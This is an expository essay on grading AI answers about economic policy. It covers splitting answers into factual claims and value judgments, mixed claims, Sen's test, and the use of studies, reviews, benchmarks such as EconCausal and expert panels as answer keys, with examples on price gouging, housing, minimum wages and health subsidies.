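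The Redistribution video presented facts as well as the argument that a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Afterwards, 10 percentage points more people called income inequality a serious issue, but the share who thought high earners were entitled to keep their income did not measurably change. The video seems more likely to have informed people who already cared about inequality than to have changed their principles.

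People were misinformed about taxes. On average, they believed that the top income tax rate in the 1950s was 33%, when it was 91%, and that a middle-income household paid about twice as much of its income in tax as it really did. Stantcheva paid most of the participants for accurate answers, and the errors stayed almost the same, so people weren't just being careless or giving answers that suited their political side. Those who overestimated taxes were more satisfied with the current tax system. But these errors were less related to people's views on whether taxes should reduce inequality.

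### Low knowledge and strong politics

Nordhaus and Rivers (2023), in *The People and the Experts*, attribute much more of the gap to ignorance. They objected that Sapienza and Zingales had used technical questions, including one about the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that was unlikely to come up in everyday conversation. They asked 2,056 members of the public and 36 economists from the Chicago panel simpler questions, using identical wording for both groups.

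Large gaps remained between economists and the public. Nordhaus and Rivers scored each reply from −1, for complete disagreement with the expert view, to +1, for complete agreement. Economists averaged 0.62 and the public −0.04 on whether the gains from free trade far outweigh its effects on jobs at home. The averages were 0.66 and 0.08 on whether speculators are the main cause of swings in the oil price. Only 22% of the public knew that bond prices fall when interest rates rise, and 38% could tell fiscal policy (spending and taxes) from monetary policy. The last two questions have textbook answers, and a hidden assumption about government can't explain why people get them wrong.

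For each of 15 economic and scientific questions, Nordhaus and Rivers then picked the five personal traits that best predicted whether people gave the expert answer. Political and ideological traits were the largest group among these 75 predictors, although the paper puts their number at 25 in one place and 31 in another. Formal education was rarely on the list. They think ideology and religion influence answers that should depend on knowledge.

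This seriously challenges the idea that the public merely reads the questions differently, but it doesn't make the gap one of values. A person's politics may explain why she believes that speculators drive the oil price, but evidence could still refute that belief. A rater's party helps explain his opinions, but a grader must still check whether each objection is factual.

Caplan and Miller's *Positive vs. Normative Economics* gives another reason not to infer from who a person is whether their objection is about facts or values. Using two national surveys, they found that very similar traits predict people's factual beliefs about the economy and their value judgments. Education was by far the strongest predictor of both. More educated people leaned towards economists' views on both, as did men and people with secure jobs or rising incomes. If well-educated raters prefer an answer that favours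 free trade, they may know more about trade, care less about the people it harms, or both.

Caplan and Miller disagree with Nordhaus and Rivers about education. The difference may come partly from their methods. Nordhaus and Rivers compared education with a long list of other traits, including trust in particular institutions and views on abortion, and kept only the top five for each question. Education could influence people's answers through several of those traits without being in the top five itself.

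Nordhaus and Rivers also found that many opinions were weak. On average, a quarter of the public answered "don't know". Half of the sample saw a reversed version of each statement, and about 15% of people seemed to switch sides depending on the wording, usually because they tended to agree with whatever they read. Wording affected the economists' answers too. Of 34 who judged whether income differences mainly reflect skill and effort, those who saw the negative version favoured that explanation much more than those who saw the positive one.

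Expert opinion is difficult to use as a measure of what the public knows because experts' answers can change from one survey to the next. In 2019, 42% of the Chicago panel agreed that robots and artificial intelligence would substantially increase long-term unemployment, and 24% disagreed. When Nordhaus and Rivers put a simpler version of the statement to the panel in 2022, 16% agreed and 75% disagreed. A member of the public who expected job losses throughout would have agreed with most of the economists who took a position in 2019, but would have been counted as wrong in 2022.

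Dated forecasts are a fairer test, because the outcome eventually shows who was right. beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey that collected such forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of the experts expected significant progress in AI but no transformation of the economy in the near term, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). That forecast can be checked against growth figures, whatever anyone thinks of AI.

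### New housing and rents

Housing is the clearest case of a mainly factual gap. In *The Folk Economics of Housing*, Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2025) surveyed Americans in cities and suburbs three times between March 2022 and May 2023. They asked people to predict how prices and rents for existing homes would change if looser building rules or better technology increased the number of homes in their metropolitan region, usually by 10% over five years.

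Only a quarter to a third of respondents expected prices or rents to fall, while between a third and a half expected them to rise. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can housing policy overcome lousy folk economic thinking?*, Elmendorf summarized the replies as roughly 40% expecting an increase, 30% a decrease and 30% no change. According to Reason (2025), a few recent national polls found similar doubts, even though city and state polls suggest that voters are keen on new housing.

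The evidence favours the minority who expected a fall. In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Elmendorf and his colleagues cite a study of Auckland, where the city allowed denser building across a wide area. Rents were 20–30% lower than the study estimated they would have been without the reform. In Germany, a 1% increase in the flow of new homes lowered a city's average rents by about 0.2%. *Supply Skepticism Revisited* follows up a 2019 review by Been, Ellen and O'Regan, who concluded that more supply lowers prices and rents or slows their growth. The effect of one new building on its own street is harder to determine, but the survey was about whole regions.

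Differences over goals explain little here. Elmendorf and his colleagues asked people whether they would like future prices and rents in their city to be higher, lower or the same, if nothing else changed. Among renters, 85% chose lower, as did more than 55% of homeowners. Some owners may have chosen it to avoid seeming greedy. But owners and renters also made similar predictions about new supply, and their predictions would probably have differed if owners were adjusting their beliefs to protect their home values.

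People could follow the same reasoning in other markets. Between 50% and 60% predicted that better fertiliser would lower grain prices, that free-trade agreements would make consumer goods cheaper, and that training more plumbers would reduce plumbers' wages. When asked how a shortage of new cars affects used-car prices, 85% gave the economists' answer. They had just lived through such a shortage during the pandemic. Few people, though, have seen the number of homes in their region jump, and the new buildings they do see tend to be expensive and in places where rents are already rising.

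These predictions may be too unstable to count as beliefs. When people took more than one of the surveys, their answers about housing supply were only slightly more consistent than random guesses would have been. Their views on who was to blame for high prices, most often developers and landlords, were much more stable. A rater who marks down the sentence "more building would lower rents" may therefore be acting on a guess she would not repeat next month.

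Explanations can shift these views. Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY?* (2024) quotes a follow-up experiment by the same researchers, in which several kinds of information improved people's understanding of housing markets and raised their support for looser building rules, by 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations. The most effective was a short animated video showing how people who move into an expensive new building free up older homes, and how the people who move into those free up cheaper ones. The video may have had more success than Sapienza and Zingales's test because it gave people a reason, while the test told them only what experts believe. However, the video came from an advocacy group, so it may have won support in ways other than correcting a belief.

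Nall (2025), in *Can Economic Fact-Checking Remedy Incorrect Beliefs About Housing Markets?*, doubts that the growing evidence will persuade the sceptics. In the original surveys, people's predictions about prices were only weakly related to the policies they supported. That may mean the predictions don't matter much to them, but answers this unstable would look weakly related to almost anything.

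Rent control is harder to classify. Elmendorf and his colleagues found that more than 85% of the public supports it, and they contrast this with a survey in which 2% of economists agreed that a cap on rents in large apartment buildings would make middle-income Americans better off. But the economists were asked about a cap's effect, and the public was asked whether to have one. Someone could agree with economists that a cap discourages building and still support it because she cares more about keeping current tenants in their homes than about housing future ones.

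## Sorting the claims in an answer

Survey designers can ask what a rent cap would do and whether to have one as two separate questions. A model's answer often runs the two together in one sentence, so a grader has to pull them apart before judging either. This takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, and add any claim that the argument needs but leaves unsaid.
2. Ask of each claim what someone could observe that would show it to be false. If there is such an observation, at least in principle, the claim is factual.
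3. Ask of each verdict whether any change in the facts would make the speaker give it up.
4. Where a word both describes something and praises or condemns it, as "fair" and "excessive" do, name the standard behind it.

### From sentences to claims

A sentence is usually too large a unit to grade. "Rent caps protect tenants but reduce building, and protecting tenants matters more" contains a claim about tenants, a claim about building and a judgment about which matters more. A rater who gives the sentence a single mark can't show which of these she objected to.

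Unstated claims are harder to spot. An argument from facts to a verdict always relies on at least one value judgment, even if it seems too obvious to state. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik (2019) gives the example of a society whose people become healthier, better educated and more secure. It doesn't follow that the society is better off in any respect unless we assume that health, education and security are good. A grader needn't write down that assumption, since hardly anyone would dispute it, but she should write down any unstated value judgment that a sensible reader might reject and any unstated factual claim that the answer relies on.

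She should also check that the answer itself makes the claim, because models often report what other people think. Mongin's *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* distinguishes whether a statement contains an evaluative word from whether the speaker sincerely asserts it. "Some economists believe that raising interest rates is a good policy" contains the word "good", but the writer hasn't endorsed the policy. In one of Mongin's examples, the writer adds that these economists don't realise a rise would slow the recovery, which would be bad. The writer has now made his own prediction and value judgment. An answer can similarly look balanced, with several sentences of "critics argue", but then take a side after a "however".

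### Would any fact change the verdict?

The third step comes from a 1967 essay by the economist Amartya Sen, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam discusses in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004). Sen called a value judgment "basic" to a person if no conceivable change in her factual assumptions would make her revise it, and non-basic otherwise.

Sen gives the example of someone who judges that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. He would ask her whether she would say the same if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. If not, she was assuming something about who gets the extra income, and evidence about that could change her judgment.

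The questions can continue for several rounds. Sen imagined someone who thinks the government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output, because he believes this causes inflation. If he comes to doubt that theory, he may retreat to the more general view that the government shouldn't do anything that causes inflation. But that view may also depend on a factual belief, perhaps that inflation hurts people with small savings, and the questioner can then ask about that belief.

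The test can show that a judgment is non-basic, but it can't show that one is basic. A single imagined case that changes the speaker's mind proves that her judgment depends on facts. If ten cases don't change her mind, an eleventh still might, and nobody has considered every possible circumstance. Sen used this point against Robbins, who thought that people who disagree about the morality of charging interest had no room for argument. Sen asked how Robbins could be sure that neither side's view depended on a belief about facts.

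The same doubt applies to the rater who opposed the hurricane answer because shopkeepers have a right to set their own prices. A study of shops' stocks gave him no reason to change his grade. But he might hesitate if only one shop in a town were still standing and a day's water cost more than most families had in cash. If he would accept a price limit there, his view depends partly on the belief that buyers can usually go elsewhere.

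Graders can't always question the person behind a view, and a model may answer differently if asked again. But graders can still apply the test to the reasons in the answer by asking whether the verdict would have any support left if the facts it cites were false.

### The hurricane answer, claim by claim

The model's answer was "banning price rises after a hurricane keeps shops stocked and is fair to poor families, so the state should do it". It contains three claims and relies on at least three more.

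| Claim | Stated? | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban keeps shops better stocked than they would otherwise be | Yes | Factual | Emptier shelves where a ban applied than in similar places without one |
| Poor families get more of the goods under a ban | No | Factual | Sales records showing that they got less |
| A ban is fair to poor families | Yes | Depends on what "fair" means | Depends on what "fair" means |
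| No other measure would help poor families more | No | Factual, once "help" has a definition | Evidence that free water or cash helped more |
| These benefits matter more than a shopkeeper's freedom to set prices | No | Value judgment | No observation alone, though new facts might change someone's mind |
| The state should ban price rises | Yes | Verdict | Failure of the claims it relies on |

The claim about stocks compares what happens under a ban with what would have happened without one. Empty shelves alone don't refute it, since a hurricane also closes roads. A better test would compare towns on either side of a state border after the same storm, where only one state has a ban. Even then, full shelves may be a bad sign. A shop that charges $15 for a case of water may have plenty left because its customers can't afford it.

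That is why the unstated claim about poor families matters so much. Suppose a shop has 100 cases of water, which normally cost $5 each. Under a ban, the first 25 customers buy all of it, taking four cases each. If five of those customers are poor, poor families get 20 cases. Without a ban, the price rises to $15 and 100 customers buy one case each. If 30 of them are poor, poor families get 30 cases, more than under the ban, although they pay three times as much per case. If only ten poor customers can afford the higher price, poor families get ten cases, so the ban helps them.

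The result depends on who reaches the shop first, how much they buy and how many people can pay $15. It also depends on whether the higher price attracts more deliveries and whether the shop limits each customer to one case. These are all factual questions, and none of them appear in the answer. A grader who classifies the whole phrase "fair to poor families" as a value judgment would not check them.

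"Fair" could mean several things here. A rule might be fair if poor families get at least as much water as they would have without it, in which case the sales records could show that the ban was unfair. Or a rule might be fair if nobody makes extra money from an emergency. By this definition, the ban may be fair even if poor families get less water, and the sales records are irrelevant. The answer doesn't define "fair", and the grader shouldn't choose the definition that makes the answer easiest to mark right or wrong.

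The word "so" also implies that the reason given settles the choice. Sen observed that many value judgments give a reason for a choice without settling it, just as someone can call one coat nicer than another and still buy the cheaper one. A reader can agree that the ban is fair to poor families and still oppose it because the state could hand out water instead.

Sorting the claims also shows which one each rater disputes. The rater who expects the shelves to empty disputes the claim about stocks, while the rater who defends shopkeepers disputes the judgment that these benefits matter more than shopkeepers' freedom. The grading instructions determine how many marks to deduct for each objection.

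### Automating the first sort

Models can already do some of this work. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding factual claims in political speeches. It counts a sentence as a factual claim if the sentence explicitly presents a verifiable fact, even if it also expresses an opinion. When a governor says he is proud that the state has run projects in almost all of its 67 counties, he is making a factual claim because a fact-checker can check where the projects were. Some earlier researchers had left out all opinions, but Ni and colleagues object that "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" can do as much harm as the same sentence without "I believe".

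In their definition, a fact is verifiable if the sentence gives enough detail to guide someone checking it. "Birmingham is small" doesn't give enough detail. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is better, and adding "in population size" specifies what to look up.

The method puts each sentence to a language model in three ways:

- The model says straight away whether the sentence contains any objective information.
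- The model separates the objective from the subjective parts, extracts the fact, and explains whether anyone could verify it.
- The model argues that the sentence contains verifiable information and then argues that it doesn't, and a further request to the model picks the better argument.

Models can favour an argument because of where it appears on the page, so the last request runs twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and each result counts as half a vote. The sentence is classed as a factual claim if it gets more than one and a half of the three votes.

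Ni and colleagues tested the method on 816 sentences from governors' 2022 speeches. Two experts labelled the sentences separately, then discussed their disagreements to settle the correct labels.

| Sentences | GPT-4 correct | Experts correct, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 816 | 86% | 93% |
| All votes agreed (49% of sentences) | 98% | 95% |
| Votes differed (51% of sentences) | 75% | 91% |

The comparison probably overstates the experts' accuracy, because they decided the correct labels themselves. Even so, GPT-4 did better than the experts on the sentences where its votes all agreed. A grading team could likewise use agreement among a model's votes to decide which sentences a person should check. The models tested date from June 2023, and current ones are far stronger, so the percentages are a poor guide to how models would score today.

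The mistakes are still useful as a list of things to watch for. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, made 34 errors on sentences where all its votes agreed, and 33 of them were missed factual claims. Several of those claims were embedded in opinions. For example, when a governor said that short-term thinking can't solve big problems like climate change, the model missed the claim about cause and effect. GPT-4 made only six errors on its unanimous sentences, and in most of them it found a factual claim where there was none. For example, it counted the names of mountains in a rhetorical flourish as facts. It also missed a claim about a pension fund because the sentence called the fund only "it", and the name appeared too far back to be included in the model's input.

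The definition has three drawbacks for grading. First, the label covers a whole sentence, so the method could correctly call the hurricane answer a factual claim without classifying the verdict in it. Extracting the fact, as in the second way of asking, is closer to what a grader needs. Second, the fact must be explicit, which excludes the unstated claim that poor families would get more of the goods. Third, sentences too vague to check are classed as opinions. That makes sense for a fact-checker with limited time, but in grading it would reward evasive answers. "Tariffs barely affect prices" might go unchecked, while "tariffs raise prices by less than 1%" would be checked. A grader should put vague factual claims in a separate category.

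### Mixed claims and their hidden standards

Some statements remain hard to sort even after a grader splits the answer carefully. Mongin imagines asking economists which of several statements are value judgments. He expects nearly all of them to call "the more equal the income distribution, the more just it is" a value judgment, and most to say that a statistical comparison of inequality in income and in wealth is not one. But he thinks they would disagree about "people with less than $5 a day are living in a state of poverty". A survey can count the people below $5, but the word "poverty" also implies a view about what a person needs.

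In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova (2018) introduces the term "mixed claim" for statements about causes or correlations that involve at least one concept whose definition depends on a value judgment. Her examples include "unemployment negatively impacts well-being". Researchers can test this with data, but first they must decide what it means to live well and who counts as involuntarily out of work. The term also fits statements that aren't about causes or correlations, such as "half the budget is wasted".

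Even choosing how to measure something can involve a value judgment. In a thesis on Alexandrova's work, Gost discusses an economist who says that receiving a dollar improves a person's well-being, other things being equal. The economist could test this by observing what people choose or by asking them, and the choice between these methods depends on a view of what well-being is. Alexandrova warns that researchers may not notice such a judgment ("value inattention") and so impose it on other people ("value imposition"). A rater can do both by interpreting "excessive" by her own standard, without realising that there are others, and then marking the answer false.

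Alexandrova wants scientists to follow rules for using mixed claims properly rather than avoid them. The first step is to make the value judgments in methods and measures visible. A grader can do this by rewriting the claim with its standard spelled out.

Whether the claim "the shop charged an excessive price for generators after the storm" is true depends on the standard for "excessive". In this example, the shop bought generators for $400 and sold them for $500 before the storm. Afterwards it paid $700 for each one, including delivery, and charged $850. The price rose by 70%, which is excessive if the standard is a limit of, for example, 25% above the old price. But the shop's markup over its own cost fell from 25% to 21%, so the price isn't excessive if the standard is the markup. Once the claim states its standard, it is factual and could be checked against receipts. A rater who prefers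 the other standard is objecting to the choice of standard. If the user asked whether the price broke a particular law, the answer has to use that law's standard.

"Efficient" needs the same treatment because, as Mongin notes, its meanings in economics range from clearly factual to frankly evaluative. One power station is more efficient than another if it produces more electricity from the same amount of coal, which anyone with the right instruments can check. Economists more often call a situation efficient when no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. By this definition, it can be efficient for one man to own everything, because taking anything from him would make him worse off.

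"Competitive markets are efficient" can be a mathematical result about idealised markets, a factual claim about real ones, or praise. An answer that uses the mathematical result to settle what happens in a town with one open shop makes a mistake, because that market isn't competitive.

### When benefits exceed costs

The phrases "better off on average" and "benefits exceed costs" are easier to sort with numbers. Suppose a reform gives 90 people $100 each, a total of $9,000, and costs ten others $500 each, a total of $5,000. The net gain is $4,000, or an average of $40 for each of the 100 people affected.

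Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. This reform isn't one, because ten people lose. Few real policies pass this test. Putnam points out that even the defeat of Nazi Germany would fail, because it made Hitler worse off.

Whether a change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that someone gains and no one loses, is a factual matter once "gain" and "lose" have a clear meaning. Calling the change good also requires a value judgment. According to Mongin, the economists who developed this approach in the mid-twentieth century kept that judgment separate from the definition. Most people readily accept the judgment, but someone who dislikes inequality for its own sake might not welcome a change that gives a billionaire another million dollars and everyone else nothing.

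Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested a looser standard in 1939. A change is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still be better off. In the example, each of the 90 winners could pay $60, which would raise $5,400 and give each loser $540. Everyone would then be $40 better off than before the reform. The reform and the payments together would be a Pareto improvement, but the reform alone meets the Kaldor–Hicks standard even if the winners pay nothing.

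When an answer says that a policy's benefits exceed its costs, it often means only that the dollar gains exceed the dollar losses. Adding up the dollars still involves a value judgment, because it gives every dollar the same welfare weight, whoever gains or loses it. Suppose a reform produces $9,000 in gains and costs ten poor people $5,000 in total. If someone counts each of the losers' dollars double, the loss becomes $10,000 and the reform does $1,000 more harm than good. The net benefit turns negative once the weight on their dollars exceeds 1.8. Two people can therefore agree on every dollar gained and lost and still disagree about whether the benefits exceed the costs.

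"The benefits exceed the costs" is therefore a mixed claim. A rater who wants to mark it false should say whether she disputes the $9,000 in gains, the $5,000 in losses or the equal weighting of every dollar. This is easier if the answer reads "gains total $9,000 and losses $5,000, counting every dollar equally", which anyone can check.

"People are better off by $40 on average" is factual if it refers only to money. It becomes a mixed claim if "better off" also covers security or free time, because someone then has to decide how much an hour of free time is worth in dollars. Even when the claim is true, it leaves out the ten people who lost $500 each. A rater can fairly call that a serious omission, but it doesn't make the average wrong.

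### Should graders drop the distinction?

Some economists oppose dividing statements into factual claims and value judgments. In *Are So-called Normative Statements Practically the Same as ... So-called Positive Statements?*, Klein, Briggeman and colleagues (2021) argue that any "ought" statement means practically the same as some statement that economists would call factual. Their main example pairs "the reform ought to be favored" with a statement that the reform would have positive net consequences for humankind.

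A survey mailed to 3,000 economics professors in the United States got 574 replies. It described three reforms: liberalising immigration, regulating marijuana like alcohol, and changing how the government approves new drugs. Most of the professors rated both kinds of statement on a five-point scale, as if speaking as economists in a radio interview. The statement about consequences came in four versions, which gave 12 comparisons across the three reforms. On average, the two ratings differed by 0.01 points. Depending on the comparison, 50% to 82% of people gave identical ratings.

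However, the average is tiny because differences on individual issues cancel out. On immigration, the professors agreed 0.19 points less strongly that the reform ought to be favoured than that its consequences would be good. On marijuana, they agreed 0.26 points more strongly. Both differences had the same direction in all four versions, so they are probably more than noise. Klein and colleagues argue that such differences should balance out over many issues, but they acknowledge that the average might not have been so close to zero with other issues. They also say that a survey alone could never prove that two statements mean the same thing.

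A bigger problem is that "positive net consequences" is a mixed claim, because someone has to weigh the gains against the losses. Economists may well treat it as a verdict. Klein and colleagues anticipate this reply and ask what general criterion would make such a statement normative. One possible criterion is whether two people who agree about every gain and loss could still disagree about the statement. They could disagree about net consequences, as the reform with 90 winners shows, but not about whether unemployment fell. Economists do seem to treat the two kinds of claim differently. In Sapienza and Zingales's comparison, far more of the panel agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment than that it was worth the cost.

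Klein and colleagues also ask whether it is normative to say that the discovery of antibiotics advanced human well-being. This is a mixed claim by the criterion above, but it is true under almost any standard of well-being that people hold. A grader can therefore mark an answer wrong for denying it without choosing between those standards.

If Klein and colleagues are right, graders would have to drop two labels but could keep most of the procedure. They could still break "positive net consequences" down into who gains, who loses and by how much, and ask which part a rater disputes. Klein and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with plainer contrasts, such as precise and loose, or uncontroversial and controversial. This is good advice for written comments, since "the size of this effect is too vague to check" is more useful to a colleague than "normative". Klein and colleagues also complain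 that people use the distinction to silence others. A grader does this by dismissing an objection with "that's just your values", when applying Sen's test would have continued the discussion.

Putnam objects that some words can't be divided into a factual part and a value part. Calling a ruler cruel both describes and condemns him, and nobody can learn to tell courage from rashness without some sense of which risks are worth taking. He finds the same mixture in terms that economists need to describe poverty, such as "well nourished" and "premature mortality". If he is right, a grader who defines premature death as death before 65 has replaced the term with a rough substitute rather than isolated its factual part. She can still check how many people died before 65, as long as she remembers that this is a substitute. Putnam accepts that people can distinguish value judgments from other statements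 for ordinary purposes, but he rejects the idea that values are beyond reasoned argument. Someone who calls selling a generator for $850 "exploitation" may take the word back on learning that the shop paid $700 for it, or may explain why even a $150 profit is too much after a storm.

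## What can serve as the correct answer

In economic policy, graders usually check an answer's factual claims against an effect measured by one study, a range of estimates from many studies, or a vote among experts. The same claim can pass by one of these standards and fail by another. "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" is a good test case because economists have studied it for nearly a century and still disagree.

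### One measured effect

Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* compares American states that raised their minimum wages after 2013 with states that kept the federal minimum. By 2023–2025, average restaurant pay had grown about 7.7% more in the states that raised the minimum. The number of restaurant jobs per person had changed by 0.3%, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

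With this key, a grader can reject the claim that the increases eliminated a tenth of these states' restaurant jobs, but not the claim that they eliminated 2%, because the margin of error runs from a loss of 3.0% to a gain of 3.6%. If she reads the 0.3% estimate as "no jobs lost", she will mark the 2% claim wrong even though the evidence doesn't contradict it.

A single study works best as the correct answer when the claim is about the place, period and group it covered. Dube's figures are weak evidence of what a much higher minimum wage would do to care homes in a poor region.

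### A range of estimates

For broader claims, a grader can use a review of many studies. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) collects 88 studies of minimum wages in the United States, Canada, Britain and several EU countries. It expresses each result as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average wage. If a higher minimum raises restaurant workers' average pay by 10% and 1.3% of the jobs disappear, the elasticity is −0.13, which was the median of the 72 studies published in journals. An elasticity of −1 would mean that job losses cancel everything low-wage workers as a group would otherwise have gained, while at −0.13 they cancel about 13% of it.

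Many older reviews instead divided the change in jobs by the change in the legal minimum, which makes results hard to compare. An elasticity of −0.05 by the older measure is small for teenagers, about 40% of whom earn the minimum, but large for college graduates, because very few of them do. A rater who sees "the elasticity is −0.05" in an answer can't tell whether it means many lost jobs or few unless she knows which workers and which measure it refers to.

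Dube and Zipperer call an effect small if the elasticity is above −0.4, and they include positive estimates in this group. It contains 51 of the 72 published studies. Another 12 studies found large losses, with elasticities below −0.8, and the remaining nine fell in between. The cut-offs are partly a matter of taste, as Dube and Zipperer acknowledge, but the distribution is still useful for grading:

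| Sentence in an answer | Checked against the range |
|---|---|
| "Most studies find that minimum wages cost few jobs or none" | Correct |
| "Studies disagree, and some find large losses" | Correct, but omits that these are a minority |
| "Minimum wages always destroy jobs" | Too strong, since 41% of the published American studies have a positive estimate |
| "If restaurant pay rises by 10%, a fifth of the jobs will go" | Unsupported, since it implies an elasticity of −2 |

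Counting how many studies found job losses can be misleading. In a group of 36 studies that Dube and Zipperer examined separately, about two thirds had negative estimates, but the median elasticity was only −0.20. So "most studies find job losses" and "most studies find small effects" can both be true, and an answer key that records only the direction of the effect would leave out its size.

The range also depends on which studies a reviewer includes. A 2022 review by Neumark and Shirley found positive estimates in 28% of American studies, compared with Dube and Zipperer's 41%. The two teams read the evidence similarly, agreeing on the direction of the effect in 33 of the 36 studies that both included. But Dube and Zipperer left out 33 studies that Neumark and Shirley included, nearly all because they had no usable estimate of the effect on wages. Only 15% of those 33 were positive. The exclusion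 is sensible, since it is hard to blame a law for lost jobs without evidence that it raised pay, but it moves the range towards zero, and a grading team that adopts the range should know this.

The median also varies with publication date, from −0.45 for studies published in the 2000s to 0.00 for those published since 2020. Reviews go out of date quickly, and Dube and Zipperer (2025) have since expanded their online collection to 97 studies.

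### The same data, a different answer

The newer, smaller estimates may not last either. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, re-examined an influential 2019 study by Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer. That study looked at 138 minimum-wage increases between 1979 and 2016, comparing each state that raised its minimum with states that didn't over the same years, and found almost no effect on the number of jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez used the same method and almost the same data but changed several other choices, and generally found significant job losses, especially in restaurants.

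One of those choices was to divide jobs by population. Suppose a state has a million people and 600,000 jobs, or 60 jobs for every 100 people. If both numbers fall by 1%, the state loses 6,000 jobs but still has 60 for every 100 people. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez report that population tends to fall after minimum-wage increases, so the ratio understates the job losses. The 2019 study also counted only jobs paying from $4 below the new minimum to $5 above it. If a restaurant closes, its manager loses her job too, but her pay may be above that range.

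Whether to divide by population depends partly on the question. Someone who wants to know how many jobs a state lost should count jobs, but someone asking whether residents are less likely to have work has a reason to divide by population. Dube's restaurant figures also use jobs per head, so "the increases cost restaurant jobs" and "the increases did not lower restaurant employment per head" could both be true of the same states.

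A grader might sum up this dispute as "mixed" in the answer key. That could mean that the effect differs between groups, for example because employers replace teenagers with adults, or that researchers disagree about the same workers. If the key doesn't specify which, "the evidence is mixed" will get full marks, even though a model could write that about almost any policy without knowing anything about it. If the key gives the range of estimates instead, the grader can check for more, such as the typical size of the effect and how many studies found a large one.

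### How EconCausal labels a study

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, built a large test for language models by taking one published finding as the key to each question. They started with 5,006 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, all of which had later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. A language model read each paper three times and listed pairs of causes and outcomes, such as a minimum-wage increase and employment. The team kept pairs that came up in at least two of the three readings and labelled each by majority vote, using the result that the paper's authors preferred:

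| Label | Result reported in the study |
|---|---|
| + | A statistically significant positive effect |
| − | A statistically significant negative effect |
| None | No statistically significant effect |
| Mixed | Effects that differ between groups or methods, or equally central results with opposite signs |

(This "Mixed" label has nothing to do with mixed claims.)

The model also wrote a short description of each study's setting. Three other models then scored the items for quality, and the team discarded 27.3% of them, leaving 10,490 items from 2,595 papers. Economics professors checked a sample and approved 86.6% of the items in it that had passed the filter, so roughly one in seven of the remaining items may be flawed.

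In the basic task, a model reads the setting, the cause and the outcome, and predicts the label. The best models got about 84% right. Across the tasks, the 19 models averaged 78% on positive effects and 64% on negative ones, but only 35% on "Mixed" and 19% on "None". They seem biased toward predicting that a policy has an effect, and a model used as a grader may well have the same bias.

The answer key's main weakness is that each item depends on a single study. Lee and colleagues matched 415 pairs of studies on the same or a comparable relationship, and the two labels differed in 124 of them (30%). The paired studies can come from very different settings, such as a field experiment on insurance in China's Jiangxi province and a subsidised American insurance exchange. In 50 pairs the effects had opposite signs, which might reflect real differences between the settings.

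The other 74 disagreements involve "None" or "Mixed", and some of these may not be disagreements. Suppose two studies both estimate that a policy cut employment by 2%, with a margin of error of one percentage point in the first study and three in the second, which is smaller. The first gets a minus and the second gets "None". A grader using the second study as her answer key would mark "the policy reduced employment" wrong.

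Using the result that each paper's authors preferred creates another problem, because the correct answer would depend on which paper the item came from. For the 138 minimum-wage increases, the key would be "None" for an item from the 2019 study and a minus for one from Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez.

Lee and colleagues point out that the labels leave out the size of an effect and its uncertainty, and that leading journals publish a selective sample of research. Three economists who tried ten questions per task did worse on the basic task than the average commercial model. Ten questions is very few, but the result suggests that someone can understand economics well and still fail to guess what a particular study found. The labels are a fair answer key for what a study reported, but a much weaker one for what a policy does. Researchers have since used the labels to test models for ideological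 bias, so these limits affect that work too.

### Two votes on health insurance

If no study fits the claim, a grader may turn to a panel of experts. In January 2026, shortly after the United States let its expanded health insurance subsidies lapse, the Clark Center asked its American panel about the consequences. The Clark Center's *ACA Subsidies* lists the votes of the 41 members who responded:

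| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the subsidies, the number of uninsured Americans would rise substantially | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| The harm to the health and well-being of people who could no longer afford insurance would exceed the savings | 26 | 13 | 2 |

Weighted by the members' confidence, 95% agreed with the first statement and 67% with the second, according to the Clark Center's *Healthcare Subsidies*.

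The first is a factual claim, and the panel found it easy to judge. Richard Thaler called it "the annual check to see if we think demand curves slope down". The vote is a good provisional answer key, but it doesn't establish how many people would lose insurance. Anil Kashyap agreed while guessing, with very low confidence, that half a million fewer people would have insurance. KFF's *ACA Marketplace Survey Event Transcript* (2026) notes that the Congressional Budget Office had projected about two million more uninsured people in the first year. Either figure could count as "substantial". A reliable count of the uninsured would be a better answer key than the vote, even if it contradicted 39 professors.

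The second statement contains a factual question about how much insurance improves health. Tradeoffs' *Obamacare Subsidies at a Crossroads* (2025) describes an experiment in Oregon that compared 6,000 people who won public insurance in a lottery with 6,000 who remained uninsured. The winners used more health care, but opponents of the subsidies often cite the study as a sign that the evidence on health is limited or inconclusive. Chad Syverson, who was very confident about the first statement, voted "uncertain" on the second because he thought the evidence on health was mixed.

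But even perfect evidence on health wouldn't settle the second statement, because comparing health with savings requires putting a price on health, and no study of hospitals or insurance can show which price is right. Suppose ending the subsidies saves the government $30 billion a year and leaves two million more people uninsured, which is $15,000 saved for each of them. Suppose everyone also agrees that each of these people loses the equivalent of a tenth of a year in good health. If a healthy year is worth $100,000, the harm is $10,000 per person, which is less than the savings. If it is worth $200,000, the harm is $20,000 and the statement is true. The answer changes at $150,000.

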